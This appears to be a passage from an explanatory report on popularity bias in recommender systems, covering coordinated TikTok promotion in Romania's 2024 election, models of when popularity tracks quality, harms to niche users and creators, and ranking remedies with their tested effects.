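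The evidence of coordination is substantial. Romania's domestic intelligence service described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts linked to the campaign, which became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of the accounts were created in 2016 and had done little until that November. The service also reported that one TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to accounts that promoted Georgescu. TikTok reported removing a network of more than 27,000 fake accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that had promoted Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR.

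It is less clear who paid for what. Some of the activity came from real influencers. An agency had paid them to describe an ideal president without naming anyone, but comments under their videos named Georgescu. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that tax investigators had traced the money to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, so Georgescu's supporters may have taken over a campaign meant for someone else.

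None of this shows how much the fake accounts changed TikTok's ranking. Investigators would need TikTok's exposure records and an estimate of how often the feed would have shown the same videos without the fake likes and comments. Romania's national defence council accused TikTok of favouring Georgescu by not marking the videos as a candidate's political content, a complaint that would stand even if the fake likes had no effect on the ranking. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024, partly over the risk of coordinated manipulation of its recommender system, but opening proceedings did not mean it had found a breach.

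The effect on votes is even harder to establish. The Constitutional Court based its decision on undeclared campaign funding and an unfair advantage from the opaque use of digital technology. It did not estimate how many votes had changed. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, stressed how hard it is to prove that online campaigning altered a result, and warned courts against annulling elections based only on classified intelligence.

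Romania held the election again in May 2025 without Georgescu, whom the authorities had barred from running. George Simion, the leader of AUR, won 41% in the first round with Georgescu's backing but lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan. Romania clearly had many nationalist voters, so at least some of the engagement with Georgescu's videos probably came from real supporters. The fake accounts may have helped those supporters find the videos sooner, or they may have added little to an audience that was already growing.

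## When does popularity track quality, and who loses when it does not?

Likes from real people usually carry some information about an item's quality, unlike fake likes. Suppose 60% of listeners would like one song and 50% would like another. If ten random people hear each song, the worse one gets more likes about 25% of the time. With 100 listeners each, this falls to about 7%, and with 1,000 it almost never happens. For likes to be this reliable, listeners have to judge independently and the same number have to hear each song, but they don't have to be experts.

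Real sites break both conditions, yet popularity can still be informative about quality. Even in Music Lab's worlds, the best songs rarely did badly. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2015 study of Reddit and Hacker News by Stoddard, who estimated how many votes each article would have received if the same number of people had seen every article. Actual popularity reflected these estimates fairly strongly.

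Popularity is also useful when a system knows little about a user. Cañamares and Castells (2018), in *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, point out that a list of popular items is easy to build and a sensible default for newcomers. It may also suit occasional users after they are no longer new. Ji and colleagues found that MovieLens users who rated few films tended to favour popular ones, while those who rated many followed their own tastes.

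Popularity also has value of its own, because people can discuss a series or joke about a song only with others who know it. A system that found each viewer a different obscure film might please all of them but leave them with no film in common to discuss. Quality as defined here excludes this benefit, because it measures how people judge an item without knowing what others chose.

### When counting likes gives the right order

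Cañamares and Castells worked out when ranking by likes is the best a system can do without personalisation. A like enters the count only if someone discovers the item, likes it and records the reaction. An item's expected number of likes is therefore

people × share who would like it × share of those who discover it × share of those who then record a like

If the chances of discovering and rating an item depend only on whether the person would like it, ranking by likes and ranking by average rating (the share of an item's ratings that are positive) are both optimal. This is true whether people are more likely to rate things they love or things they hate, as long as that tendency is the same for every item.

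Popularity tracks quality less well when some items have better publicity than others. In an invented example, song X would please 600 of 1,000 people and song Y would please 300. Everyone who discovers a song rates it.

| How people discover the songs | Likes for X | Likes for Y | Positive share, X | Positive share, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each song's potential fans find it, and a tenth of other people | 300 | 150 | 88% | 68% |
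| Advertising reaches 10% of people for X and 50% for Y, whatever their taste | 60 | 150 | 60% | 30% |
| Advertising for X reaches 10% of people; Y reaches half of its potential fans and 1% of others | 60 | 150 | 60% | 96% |

In the second case, the like count favours the worse song, but the average rating still favours the better one. In the third, both favour the worse song. Cañamares and Castells also averaged over random combinations of these probabilities for 3,700 items. The like count did only slightly better than a random recommendation, and the average rating did better than the like count.

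The usual offline test can hide this problem. Researchers set aside some of a platform's ratings and check whether a system recommends the items users rated positively. A heavily advertised song has many likes in both parts of the data, so recommending it scores well even if most people would prefer something else.

Cañamares and Castells asked about 1,000 people recruited online to play roughly 100 songs each, drawn at random from the streaming service Deezer. Participants reported whether they liked each song and whether they had heard it before. Ranking songs by their number of likes clearly beat random recommendations when the ranking used all the answers. The researchers then limited the ranking to answers about songs people already knew, which is closer to the data a platform has. This ranking still looked good in the usual offline test, but it did slightly worse than random recommendations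 when measured against everyone's answers.

One possible reason is that most people who would like a hit have already heard it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people would like a song, and 90% of them have heard it, along with 10% of the others. Only 14% of the people who haven't heard it would like it. A song nobody has heard is then a better recommendation if 30% of people would like it. The shortfall in the experiment was small, though, and a random sample of a huge catalogue contains few hits, so the result doesn't show that best-seller lists are generally worse than chance.

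### Why some reliance on popularity can help

Popularity can also make up for people's imperfect judgement. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, simulated a million choices from a fixed set of items, with qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each choice depended on popularity with probability β and on quality otherwise. β therefore resembles a virality weight, except that it sets the fraction of choices based on popularity instead of popularity's weight in a score.

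In a quality-based choice, an item of quality 0.8 was twice as likely to be picked as one of quality 0.4. In a popularity-based choice, the chance of picking the item ranked r-th by popularity was proportional to r^(−α). Nematzadeh and colleagues call α the cost of exploring, because when it is high, people rarely look beyond the top few items. With 100 items, the most popular one gets 5% of popularity-based choices at α = 0.5, 19% at α = 1 and 61% at α = 2.

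If every choice depends on quality, the average quality of the chosen items is about 0.67, because people often settle for mediocre ones. If every choice depends on popularity, the average is 0.5, no better than picking at random. The average is highest when choices depend on a mixture of the two, with α = 1 and β at about 0.4.

The mixture works because quality-based choices are scattered but good on average. They gradually move better items up the ranking, and popularity-based choices then concentrate on those items. When α is low, popularity-based choices are almost random and only dilute the quality-based ones. When α is high, they go to whichever items led early, before quality-based choices have had time to move better items up. At α = 2, average quality soon stopped improving, while at α = 1 it kept rising. Above α = 1, the best level of reliance on popularity fell as exploring became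 harder.

The overall popularity ranking always matched the quality ranking less closely as β rose, though the loss was slight when β was small. Nematzadeh and colleagues suggest that a platform could estimate α by measuring how engagement declines with position in the feed, then adjust β accordingly. The platform would also need to know how well its users judge quality on their own, because if they always picked the best item, popularity could only make their choices worse.

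### Why mild bias can be worse than strong bias

Gaeta and colleagues also used a ranking with exponent α, but combined quality and popularity within each choice. In their model, the system draws K different items one at a time from a catalogue of N, with probabilities again proportional to r^(−α), and the user inspects them and picks the best. The paper's example is a shopper who searches for books on a topic, reads the reviews of the first three and buys the best of those, which may not be the best in the shop.

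If users inspect only one item, quality has no effect and any popularity order can emerge. If they inspect two and α is 0, so every item is equally likely to appear, popularity eventually matches quality exactly. In the model, even a slight preference for popular items does considerable harm.

Suppose a catalogue has 100 films, users inspect two, and the second-best film is the most popular, with the best film just behind it in popularity. The following figures come from the paper's model but do not appear in the paper.

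| α | Users who pick the second-best film | Users who pick the best film | Does the best film catch up? | Best film's share if it leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98% | 2.00% | Yes | 2% |
| 0.5 | 10.1% | 7.5% | No | 11% |
| 1 | 31% | 19% | No | 35% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% | Yes | 98% |

Mild bias gives the leading film extra exposure but rarely shows it alongside its strongest rival. At α = 0.5, 10.5% of users see the second-best film and 7.5% see the best, but only 0.4% see both. Nearly everyone who sees the second-best film is comparing it with something worse, so they pick it. It wins more often than the best film because more people see it. At α = 3, 61% of users see both films and choose the better one.

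Users can overcome the problem by comparing more items, but they may have to compare many. With 100 films and α around 0.5, Gaeta and colleagues calculate that the best film is certain to rank first only if users inspect at least nine. For any α above 0 and up to 1, the number required grows without limit as the catalogue grows. When α is above 1, the number stays below a fixed limit, and for very strong bias it falls back to two.

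The last column shows that under strong bias (α = 3), the best film gets 98% of all choices once it leads, leaving 2% for the other 99 films. With equal exposure (α = 0), the films' popularity order matches their quality order, but with two films to choose from, the average pick is only about 67th on a quality scale where the best film is 100th.

The wrong orders may matter little to users. With ten items, K = 2 and α = 1, the model can settle into four orders, but these differ only in how they rank the three best items. A viewer who gets the second-best film instead of the best has lost little, though the best film's makers may have lost most of their audience. The model also describes long-run popularity. In one simulation with ten items, popularity took about a million choices to settle, and stronger bias generally made settling slower. If posts on a feed last only 48 hours, they might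 expire before a system with strong bias corrects an early mistake.

The two models seem to disagree about α = 1, which was best in Nematzadeh and colleagues' model but falls in the harmful range of Gaeta and colleagues' model, because they measure different things. Nematzadeh and colleagues looked for the highest average quality, which can stay high even when a few of the top items are out of order. Gaeta and colleagues asked when the popularity order is guaranteed to be exactly right. In Nematzadeh and colleagues' model, the quality-based choices can also reach any item, however unpopular.

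### Users who just pick the best-seller

Some users, whom Gaeta and colleagues call naïve, take whatever carries the "best-seller" label without comparing items. If half of all users are naïve, the current leader gets at least half of the choices whatever its quality, so even careful choices by everyone else can't guarantee that items are ranked by quality.

A far smaller share of naïve users can be enough to break the guarantee. When every item has an equal chance of appearing, the best item is only slightly ahead of the second-best, as the first row of the table shows. With 100 items and users who inspect two each (K = 2), the guarantee fails once about one user in 5,000 is naïve. If users inspect ten items, it holds until the share reaches about 0.9%. By the same reasoning, at α = 3 and K = 2 it holds up to about 20%, because the best item starts with a much larger advantage. A site that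 shows items at random but also displays a best-seller badge could therefore lose the benefit of the randomness.

The model mostly assumes that everyone agrees on what is good. Gaeta and colleagues briefly tested ten items with up to three groups of users whose rankings of the items were unrelated. Adding groups lowered the average quality that users could get, because one shared ranking cannot suit people with different tastes.

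### What niche users lose

Personalisation, which is meant to solve that problem, serves some users better than others. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) compares users by how much they favour popular items. Each of its three datasets has 3,000 users, divided equally into groups with niche, middling and mainstream tastes. The table gives results for a method that matches users with similar histories. The error is the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, and popularity lift is relative to the group's own past choices.

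| Dataset and rating scale | Error, niche | Error, middle | Error, mainstream | Popularity lift, niche | Popularity lift, mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (1–5) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 64% | 20% |
| Anime (1–10) | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.31 | 74% | 8% |
| Music (1–1,000) | 54.3 | 46.8 | 49.8 | 52% | 80% |

Errors were largest for niche users in all three datasets, and again when Kowald used a form of matrix factorisation. These users' recommendations also differed most from their usual mix of genres. The differences in error are statistically significant but not large. For films, the gap between niche and mainstream users is 0.08 of a star.

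In the music results, errors were larger for mainstream listeners than for the middle group, so a taste for obscure music can't be the only thing that makes people hard to predict. Popularity lift was lowest for niche listeners, but Kowald suspects the measure is misleading here because it counts each artist once, however often someone plays them.

These are offline tests, and their design affects their results. Daniil and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing popularity bias in recommendation*, repeated three studies of niche users that had reached different conclusions about films, music and books. They traced the disagreement partly to differences in data and algorithms. It is therefore safer to say that niche users often, rather than always, get worse predictions.

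Popularity bias can also affect other groups unevenly. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (2021) tested seven algorithms and found that most intensified popularity bias for female users. Algorithms that amplified popularity less were not necessarily less accurate.

### What creators and culture lose

There is good evidence that small creators get little exposure from some recommender systems. *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test* (Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of a widely used dataset in which 3% of the items had just over 20% of the ratings but received between 60% and 100% of the recommendations, depending on the algorithm. In Lee and Hosanagar's test with real shoppers, the shift toward popular items was much smaller, but less popular categories still lost market share.

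The harm this does to the people who make the items is harder to show. Schirmer and colleagues list lost income, weaker representation of female artists, and self-censorship by creators who make what the algorithm rewards. They cite other work for these harms rather than measuring them. Lost income is the most plausible, since streaming services typically pay based on how much people listen. But plays that one musician loses usually go to another, so the total harm depends on who gains, and on whether listeners would have preferred the musician who lost out.

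The evidence for claims about culture as a whole is weaker. Schirmer and colleagues also warn that popularity bias amplifies dominant cultural norms and marginalises minorities. *Experiences of Non-Mainstream and Minority Users*, a 2024 study of music recommendation systems, used focus groups with Turkish-origin and Dutch users in the Netherlands. Most of the issues that participants raised were related to popularity bias. Focus groups can show what bothers people, but not how common the complaint is or how much music they missed.

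Sales became more concentrated in the retailer's test, but podcast listening became more varied overall in Spotify's. Schirmer and colleagues list political polarisation as a further harm, but the evidence described earlier is split on whether popularity ranking raises or lowers it. None of these measurements covers the work that artists never make because they expect nobody to find it, which may be the most serious cultural loss.

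### Do users notice or mind?

A recommendation list that looks badly skewed to a researcher can look normal to the person using it. In *I Don't Care How Popular You Are!*, Ferwerda, Ingesson and colleagues (2023) showed lists from several music recommenders to 170 people, who rarely noticed popularity bias.

Lesota, Escobedo and colleagues (2023) asked a more specific question in *Computational Versus Perceived Popularity Miscalibration in Recommender Systems* and got a different answer. People could tell which lists had more popular songs, at least when prompted. The researchers gave 56 people five personalised lists of ten songs each and asked, among other things, whether each list contained a lot of popular items. On a scale from 1 to 5, average answers ranged from 2.1 for a list of the least popular songs in the user's favourite genres to 4.3 for a neural network's list.

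Users didn't seem to mind much when a list's popularity differed from that of their own history. Lesota and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between the size of this difference and how well users thought the list matched their preferences. The list of most popular songs scored 3.8 for matching preferences, not significantly below the best list's 4.0. The list of least popular songs scored only 2.5.

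That low score is weaker evidence against obscure music than it looks. Participants saw titles and artists but did not have to listen, so they may have marked songs down because they didn't recognise them. The researchers also left this list out of the correlation because few participants knew enough of its songs, so the near-zero figure covers only the less extreme lists.

Ungruh and colleagues set a more realistic task. Forty Spotify users chose five songs for their own playlists from each of three lists of 25, one of which was designed to promote less popular songs. Participants knew fewer of the songs on that list but were no less satisfied with it. Unfamiliar songs gave them a stronger sense of discovery, which could raise satisfaction. With only 40 participants, the study could have been too small to detect a modest drop in satisfaction. People looking for new music also probably welcome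 unfamiliar songs more than people who want background music.

Discovery also suffered in an earlier experiment with an online radio station. In *User-Centric Evaluation of Session-Based Recommendations for an Automated Radio Station*, Ludewig and Jannach (2019) found that listeners rated fairly simple methods as highly as a complex deep-learning method or Spotify's recommendations, and sometimes higher. The simple methods often chose more popular tracks, which could leave listeners with fewer discoveries.

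Satisfaction is an incomplete measure of harm, because listeners can't miss a song they have never heard of. Studies of current users can also overlook the people who minded most. On the music service that Shashidhar and colleagues analysed, niche listeners were the most likely to leave, and a survey of the remaining users would have excluded those who did.

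## Which changes to ranking weaken the loop?

When a ranking formula contains a popularity signal, the simplest change is to give that signal less weight. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports a live test on a news site whose usual ranking weighted article popularity fairly strongly. Readers with personalised recommendations saw and clicked on less popular articles, on average, than readers with the usual ranking. Popularity bias was also lower among more active readers. As in Spotify's podcast test, the result depends on the ranking used for comparison, and one that strongly emphasises popularity is easy to improve on.

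Giving a popularity signal less weight, or calculating it over a shorter period, does not reduce the popularity bias that a model learns from its training data. To reduce that bias, researchers have changed the data, the training process and the finished list of recommendations. Platforms can also deliberately show items whose appeal is uncertain, or directly control how much exposure items get.

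### Correcting clicks for exposure

An item's propensity is the chance that a user sees it. Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by that chance, so a click on an item few users saw counts more.

In the earlier example of position bias, only one in five users looked at fifth place. If a shop shows two shirts 1,000 times each, the shirt in first place, which is relevant to 10% of users, gets 100 clicks, and the shirt in fifth place, which is relevant to 30%, gets 60. Counting each of those 60 clicks five times, because only a fifth of users looked, gives 300. The corrected totals of 100 and 300 match the shirts' relevance.

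The correction becomes unstable when exposure is rare. If one user in 50 looks at fiftieth place, each click there counts as 50. Suppose the shop shows the better shirt there 100 times. On average, two users see it and it gets 0.6 clicks. There is a 55% chance of no clicks at all, which gives an estimated relevance of 0. One click gives an estimate of 50%, and two give 100%. The estimates average 30%, which is correct, but each is at least 20 percentage points off. To estimate the shirt's relevance with a typical error of three percentage points, the shop would need about 230 showings in first place or about 16,600 in fiftieth.

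Engineers can cap the weights to reduce these swings, but a cap brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 10, the estimate for the shirt in fiftieth place would average only 6%.

Platforms also don't know the true chance that a user sees an item. Most methods estimate it from popularity, according to *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026). This tends to understate the exposure of obscure items, which people also find through friends or their own browsing. If 4% of users see the shirt but the shop assumes 2%, the shirt's estimated relevance averages 60% instead of 30%. An item that nobody has seen also has no clicks to weight.

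Dzhoha and colleagues avoided inverse weighting at Zalando for similar reasons. They gave the ranking model each item's position as an input during training, so that the model could attribute some clicks to position. When the model ranked items for customers, they set every item's position to the same default value. The training data covered 250 million browsing and search sessions.

In their live test, described earlier, average popularity fell by 5.7% among the top six recommendations and by 2.9% among the top 84. The number of items that together attracted the first 10% of all interactions rose by 3.1%. These changes are modest, but they came without a significant change in engagement or financial results. After the full launch, item popularity was 2.5% less skewed than before, although changes in traffic and stock could also have caused this.

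*USD* (2025) reports much larger gains in clicks from a system that corrects for both exposure and click bias on the homepage of the Chinese shopping site Taobao. In a week-long live test, click rates rose by 35.4% in one promotional block and 14.5% in another. The system also chose its training examples differently, so the corrections may not account for the whole increase. Higher click rates also don't show that attention spread across more items, since a system can raise clicks by choosing popular items that users are more likely to click.

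A cruder way to correct the data is to add synthetic ratings to items that have few real ones, as *EquiRate* (Gulsoy et al., 2025) does. In offline tests on three datasets, several versions of the method reduced popularity bias and made recommendations more diverse. Because the synthetic ratings imitate patterns in the real ones, they can even out the number of ratings per item but cannot show whether people would like an obscure item.

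### Penalties and causal models

Most proposed remedies change how the model learns. A common approach is to add a penalty for favouring popular items, so that training minimises

prediction error + λ × popularity penalty

λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is multiplied by λ and added to the error. Suppose model A has an error of 100 and a penalty of 50, while model B has an error of 104 and a penalty of 30. With λ = 0.1, A has the lower total, 105 against 107. With λ = 0.5, B has the lower total, 119 against 125. The preferred model changes from A to B at λ = 0.2, so whoever sets λ has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a list of less popular items.

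Some penalties apply whenever the model recommends something popular. Klimashevskaia and colleagues also describe penalties on the correlation between an item's popularity and its predicted score, which target items that score highly mainly because they are popular. Even with this second kind, the model can fail to distinguish a song that many people love from one that became popular through early luck.

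Causal methods try to separate a user's interest in an item from conformity, the tendency to choose what others choose. Wei and colleagues (2021), whose work the survey describes, ask what an item's score would be if only the match between user and item mattered. As a simplified example, suppose a model gives a hit song a score of 0.8 for some user, of which 0.5 comes from popularity, and gives an obscure song 0.5, of which 0.1 comes from popularity. Subtracting the popularity part leaves 0.3 for the hit and 0.4 for the obscure song, so the obscure song now ranks higher.

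Interest and conformity are hard to estimate separately. A click on an obscure song is fairly good evidence of interest, because there was no crowd to follow, but a click on a hit could reflect interest, conformity or both. What people do after pressing play may be more informative. In the reanalysis of Music Lab, popularity changed which songs people tried, but apparently not whether they downloaded them afterwards.

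Few studies have tested these methods under realistic conditions. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) screened 347 papers for remedies tested over repeated rounds of retraining or on live users, and kept 24. Two of the 24 used causal methods, one in a simulation and one in a live test, and both measured only performance, such as accuracy or clicks. Another two added penalties of the kind described above and measured fairness, one of them on live users.

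### Re-ranking the finished list

A platform can leave its model alone and reorder the list that comes out. This is cheap and works with almost any model. One formula, which Schirmer and colleagues use as a comparison for their own method, is

new score = old score / (1 + α × popularity)

Popularity here runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most popular item in the catalogue, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a hit has a score of 10 and a popularity of 1, and a niche film has a score of 8 and a popularity of 0.1. With α = 0.5, the hit drops to 6.7 and the niche film to 7.6, so the niche film moves ahead. The order switches at an α of about 0.29. The formula works as intended only for positive scores, because dividing a negative score raises it towards zero, which would help the popular item.

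This correction treats all users alike, including those who like hits. Schirmer and colleagues (2026) instead try to match each user's taste for popular items. Their method, SPREE, doesn't require retraining the model. It uses activation steering, which adjusts the numbers inside the model while it computes recommendations.

To find the right adjustment, they fed the model artificial histories, some made up only of popular items and others only of obscure ones. They averaged the model's internal numbers for each kind of history, and the difference between the averages gave them a direction, v, that leads from popular towards obscure. For each user, SPREE replaces the internal numbers x with

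x + λ × e × v

λ is the overall strength, and e measures how far the recommendations miss the user's taste. It is the share of the user's history that is less popular than their median recommendation, minus 0.5. For example, if 80% of the items in someone's history are less popular than their median recommendation, e is 0.3 and SPREE shifts their list towards obscure items. If the share is 30%, e is −0.2 and the list shifts towards popular ones. In use, a second, simpler model estimates e from x.

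In offline tests on four datasets, SPREE reduced the mismatch between users' histories and their recommendations by 4% to 16%. Shifting everyone equally towards obscure items more than doubled the mismatch on two of the datasets. This was partly because the original model already tended to recommend items slightly less popular than those in people's histories on three of the four datasets. The shift then moved many lists further from what their users had chosen before.

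SPREE probably wouldn't weaken the feedback loop across a platform, and it isn't designed to. The average popularity of recommendations hardly changed, because some users got more obscure lists while others got more popular ones. Small creators as a group might therefore gain nothing. A user's history also partly reflects what earlier rankings showed them, so matching recommendations to it can preserve an old bias.

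Klimashevskaia and colleagues tested re-ranking towards each user's taste for months on a live film-streaming platform, in a study published in 2023. Click rates did not fall, and people watched more varied content. But in their earlier offline study, the same approach matched users' tastes without significantly reducing popularity bias across the platform.

### Giving uncertain items a chance

Every correction described so far relies on engagement data the platform already has. Exploration collects new data by showing users items whose appeal is still uncertain, which makes recommendations somewhat worse for the users who are shown bad ones.

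Suppose a platform's usual video gets likes from 5% of viewers. Of ten new videos, one would get likes from 10% and the other nine from 2%. The platform gives each new video 200 views. Together they get 56 likes on average, 44 fewer than the 100 the usual video would have got from the same 2,000 views. But the platform can now identify the best new video, because it has about 20 likes and the others have about four each. Showing it instead of the usual video gains five likes per 100 views, which makes up for the lost likes after 880 views.

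If only one new video in 100 were that good, the same kind of trial would lose 584 likes and need 11,680 further views to make up for them. On a site where posts expire after two days, there might not be enough time. In both cases, a live test that ended with the trial would measure the lost likes but not the later gain, so platforms have to follow the discovered items for long enough to measure both.

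Platforms can limit how much new items worsen the feed by reserving a place for them, as X's published code does, instead of mixing them throughout. Randomly swapping neighbouring items worsens the feed even less, because their scores are usually similar. If the same item gets more clicks in the higher place, the difference measures position bias. But these swaps give little exposure to an item near the bottom of the list.

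A platform can also explore where its model is most uncertain. In the YouTube Music test described earlier, this approach helped new releases more than the other approaches did.

New items can also lose out before ranking begins. Large platforms find candidates with an index that groups similar items, which engineers often build separately from the model and refresh only periodically. In *Rethinking ANN-based Retrieval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced such an index at Meta with one that the model learns as it trains. The new index can add fresh items about once a minute. It also groups items in several ways, one of which can place new items by their content before many people have engaged with them.

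In tests on data from a platform with billions of users, the new index improved recall (the share of relevant items it found) by up to 57% for content with little prior engagement. Zhang and colleagues also report that engagement rose and popularity bias fell in live experiments, which suggests that a platform can reduce popularity bias without losing engagement. These results don't show how many of the lesser-known items later found a lasting audience.

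### Controlling exposure directly

A platform can also decide how much exposure each item should get. Ravazzi and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind for their model of competing channels. With m channels, the rule replaces the popularity signal S, a channel's share of the latest engagement, with

S − η × (S − 1/m)

The number η sets how strongly the rule pulls each channel towards an equal share. With five channels and η = 0.15, a channel with 60% of engagement gets 54% of the exposure that popularity controls. One with 5% gets 7.25%, and one with no engagement gets 3%.

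The researchers tested the rule in the earlier simulation, where popularity had 90% of the weight, quality had none, and one channel came to dominate. With η = 0.15, all five channels kept fluctuating around 20% for the full 1,500 steps.

This small correction is enough because it acts at every step. According to the model's equations, the rule removes on average 13.5% (0.9 × 0.15) of a channel's lead over an equal share each time, so the lead halves in about five steps. Chance still creates new leads, but the rule shrinks them before they can grow into a monopoly.

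Ravazzi and colleagues separately propose exploration, which guarantees every channel some exposure. If the guarantee is the same for all channels, this is the same formula written differently, since S − η(S − 1/m) equals (1 − η)S + η/m. They show that exploration prevents a permanent monopoly even when quality has no influence. It also shortens temporary monopolies, whose length scales roughly as 1/(c + η), where c is the weight on quality. By that scaling, if c is 0.01, adding an η of 0.09 would make them about a tenth as long.

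The rule takes exposure from a leading channel whether it leads because it is better or because it got lucky. This drawback could not appear in the simulation, where no channel could benefit from being better. A partial correction might also leave the best item worse off. In Gaeta and colleagues' model, mild popularity bias gave the second-best film a lasting lead that strong bias would have reversed.

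Another of Ravazzi and colleagues' rules reduces the exposure of channels that benefit from the structure of the social network. They simulated two communities that initially favoured different channels. As one community's share of the users grew, the platform needed a stronger correction to stop that community's favourite from being the more likely winner. Once the community passed a certain size, even the strongest correction they allowed was not enough.

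A less ambitious change is to cap how often a system may recommend an item. Gulsoy and colleagues describe a method by Dong, Xie and Li (2021) that sets this cap in proportion to the item's past interactions. In the five-video catalogue from the first section, a strict version would cut video A from 60 recommendations to 50 and lower the Gini coefficient from 0.60 to 0.45. The coefficient could not go any lower, because the method is based on the assumption that past engagement is deserved. A cap of this kind can stop a ranking from adding to inequality in engagement, but it doesn't reduce the inequality that already exists.

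### Do the fixes last once the system retrains?

Most published studies can't show which changes to ranking weaken the loop, because they test offline without updating the model. Stoecker and colleagues put the number at 115 of 127, citing a survey by Klimashevskaia and colleagues. The true number may be slightly lower, because Klimashevskaia and colleagues name nine studies that followed a system over time, some of which they may have counted as offline.

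The 24 studies that Stoecker and colleagues kept are more realistic, but few of them measured whether exposure became fairer, and thirteen measured only performance. According to the review's table, ten of the 24 included a live test, and only three of those measured fairness. Companies have the live users needed to test for a feedback loop, but the tests they publish mostly measure clicks and similar results.

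Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, tested two kinds of re-ranking over 50 simulated rounds. In each round, every user picked one of 30 recommended items at random and rated it, usually close to 4 out of 5. The system then retrained on the new ratings. One method promoted items outside the popular group that accounted for 80% of interactions. The other matched each user's recommendations to the mix of popular and obscure items in their history.

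On a MovieLens dataset with about 570,000 ratings, both methods reduced the popularity of recommended items throughout the 50 rounds, but the effect was notable only at strengths of 0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. On data from the review site Epinions, the effect was sometimes small even at those strengths.

The results for Epinions and MovieLens may differ partly because the loop had more influence on the Epinions data. Epinions users started with 35 ratings on average, compared with 96 for MovieLens users, so after 50 rounds simulated choices made up about 59% of the Epinions data and 34% of the MovieLens data. Results on a platform where most users have short histories might be closer to those for Epinions.

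The effect lasted in the MovieLens simulation, whereas in the YouTube Music test continued training cancelled out changes made only to the final scores. The simulated users may explain the difference. They were as likely to pick a promoted obscure film as a hit, and they liked almost everything they picked, so each round of retraining reinforced the promotion. Real users might skip the unfamiliar films, and the model would then learn to score those films lower. The YouTube Music test is better evidence of what happens when users can ignore a promotion, although it covered only one service for two weeks.

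Other simulations suggest that a fixed correction can be too weak. The survey describes a proposal by Zhu and colleagues (2021) to strengthen the correction gradually as the system runs. Holzleitner and colleagues also cite simulations by Akpinar and colleagues of systems that suggest people to connect with, as LinkedIn does. In these simulations, fairness corrections helped overall, but minority groups remained at a disadvantage in the long run.

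Live tests can also underrate a good fix. Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the gaming platform Roblox, describe in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* how a test can favour the system already in use, because that system shaped the data from which the new one learns. If the old ranking rarely showed obscure games, a new ranking that could recommend them well has little data to learn from, and a small test group adds little more. Zheng and Zhao report evidence of this effect from real experiments. A disappointing result in a small, short test is therefore weak evidence that a remedy would fail after a full launch.

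### Does reducing popularity cost accuracy?

Dzhoha and colleagues' offline results suggest that a small reduction in popularity can be made without worsening recommendations, the usual objection to these remedies, but that larger reductions do worsen them. They compared the original model with three versions of their position correction and two extreme alternatives.

| Ranking | Popularity of the top six items | Relevance of the top six items |
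|---|---|---|
| Mild correction | −4.3% | +0.2% (not significant) |
| Stronger correction | −8.7% | −1.4% |
| Strongest correction | −14.7% | −2.7% |
| Most popular items for everyone | +129% | −14.8% |
| Random items | −48% | −27% |

Zalando tested the mild version on customers. The last two rows show that the most popular items were much less relevant than the original recommendations, so more popular items aren't always more relevant.

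Offline accuracy is a biased measure. Cañamares and Castells found with songs that a test based on past engagement can give high scores for recommending well-known items that people would not prefer, so some of the apparent loss in accuracy may not be real. But this can't explain all of the losses in the table, because the relevance measure there already corrects for position bias.

The choice of model matters too. A form of matrix factorisation called iALS ended up as the most accurate method in Holzleitner and colleagues' simulation, and it generally recommended less popular items than most other methods did. On the two main datasets, however, it almost never recommended the most obscure items. It therefore looks like a good way to recommend fewer blockbusters but a poor way to help unknown creators.

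Studies that asked people give mixed answers, and most of them are old and small. The survey by Klimashevskaia and colleagues describes four:

- Steck (2011) had 20 people rank lists by usefulness. Even a small shift towards obscure items quickly made lists seem less useful.
- Yin and colleagues (2012) had 50 people rate film recommendations. A method designed for obscure films offered more novelty and still matched people's preferences well.
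- Lee and Lee (2015) had 44 people rate music artists. Their method made the recommendations fresher, but average relevance fell from 3.8 to 3.3 out of 5.
- Cremonesi and colleagues (2014) had 382 people use a simulated hotel-booking site.

The hotel study suggests that moving away from popularity ranking lowers satisfaction in some situations but not others. In the low season, when every hotel had rooms, people were most satisfied with a plain list of the most popular ones. In the high season, when the most popular hotels were typically full, a method that combined several kinds of information did best.

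Live tests are more reassuring than the studies that found a loss. Neither Zalando's correction nor the re-ranking on the film-streaming platform measurably reduced engagement. But both changes were fairly modest, and a test that finds no significant loss can still miss a small one. A platform that wanted to reduce the popularity of the items it recommends by 15% instead of 5% would need its own test, run long enough for the model to retrain on how users responded to the new recommendations.

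## What can be done outside the ranking formula?

A platform can change what users see beside each item, or slow down individual posts that spread unusually fast. Governments can also require companies to explain their rankings or offer users an alternative. Companies and regulators have mostly tried these measures for other reasons, such as improving users' wellbeing, limiting misinformation or protecting children, so few of the results show whether attention became more evenly spread.

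### Hiding the like count

Instagram ran the best-known trial. According to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*, the company announced in April 2019 that it would test hiding a post's like count from everyone except the person who posted it. It wanted the app to feel less like a competition, especially for young people.

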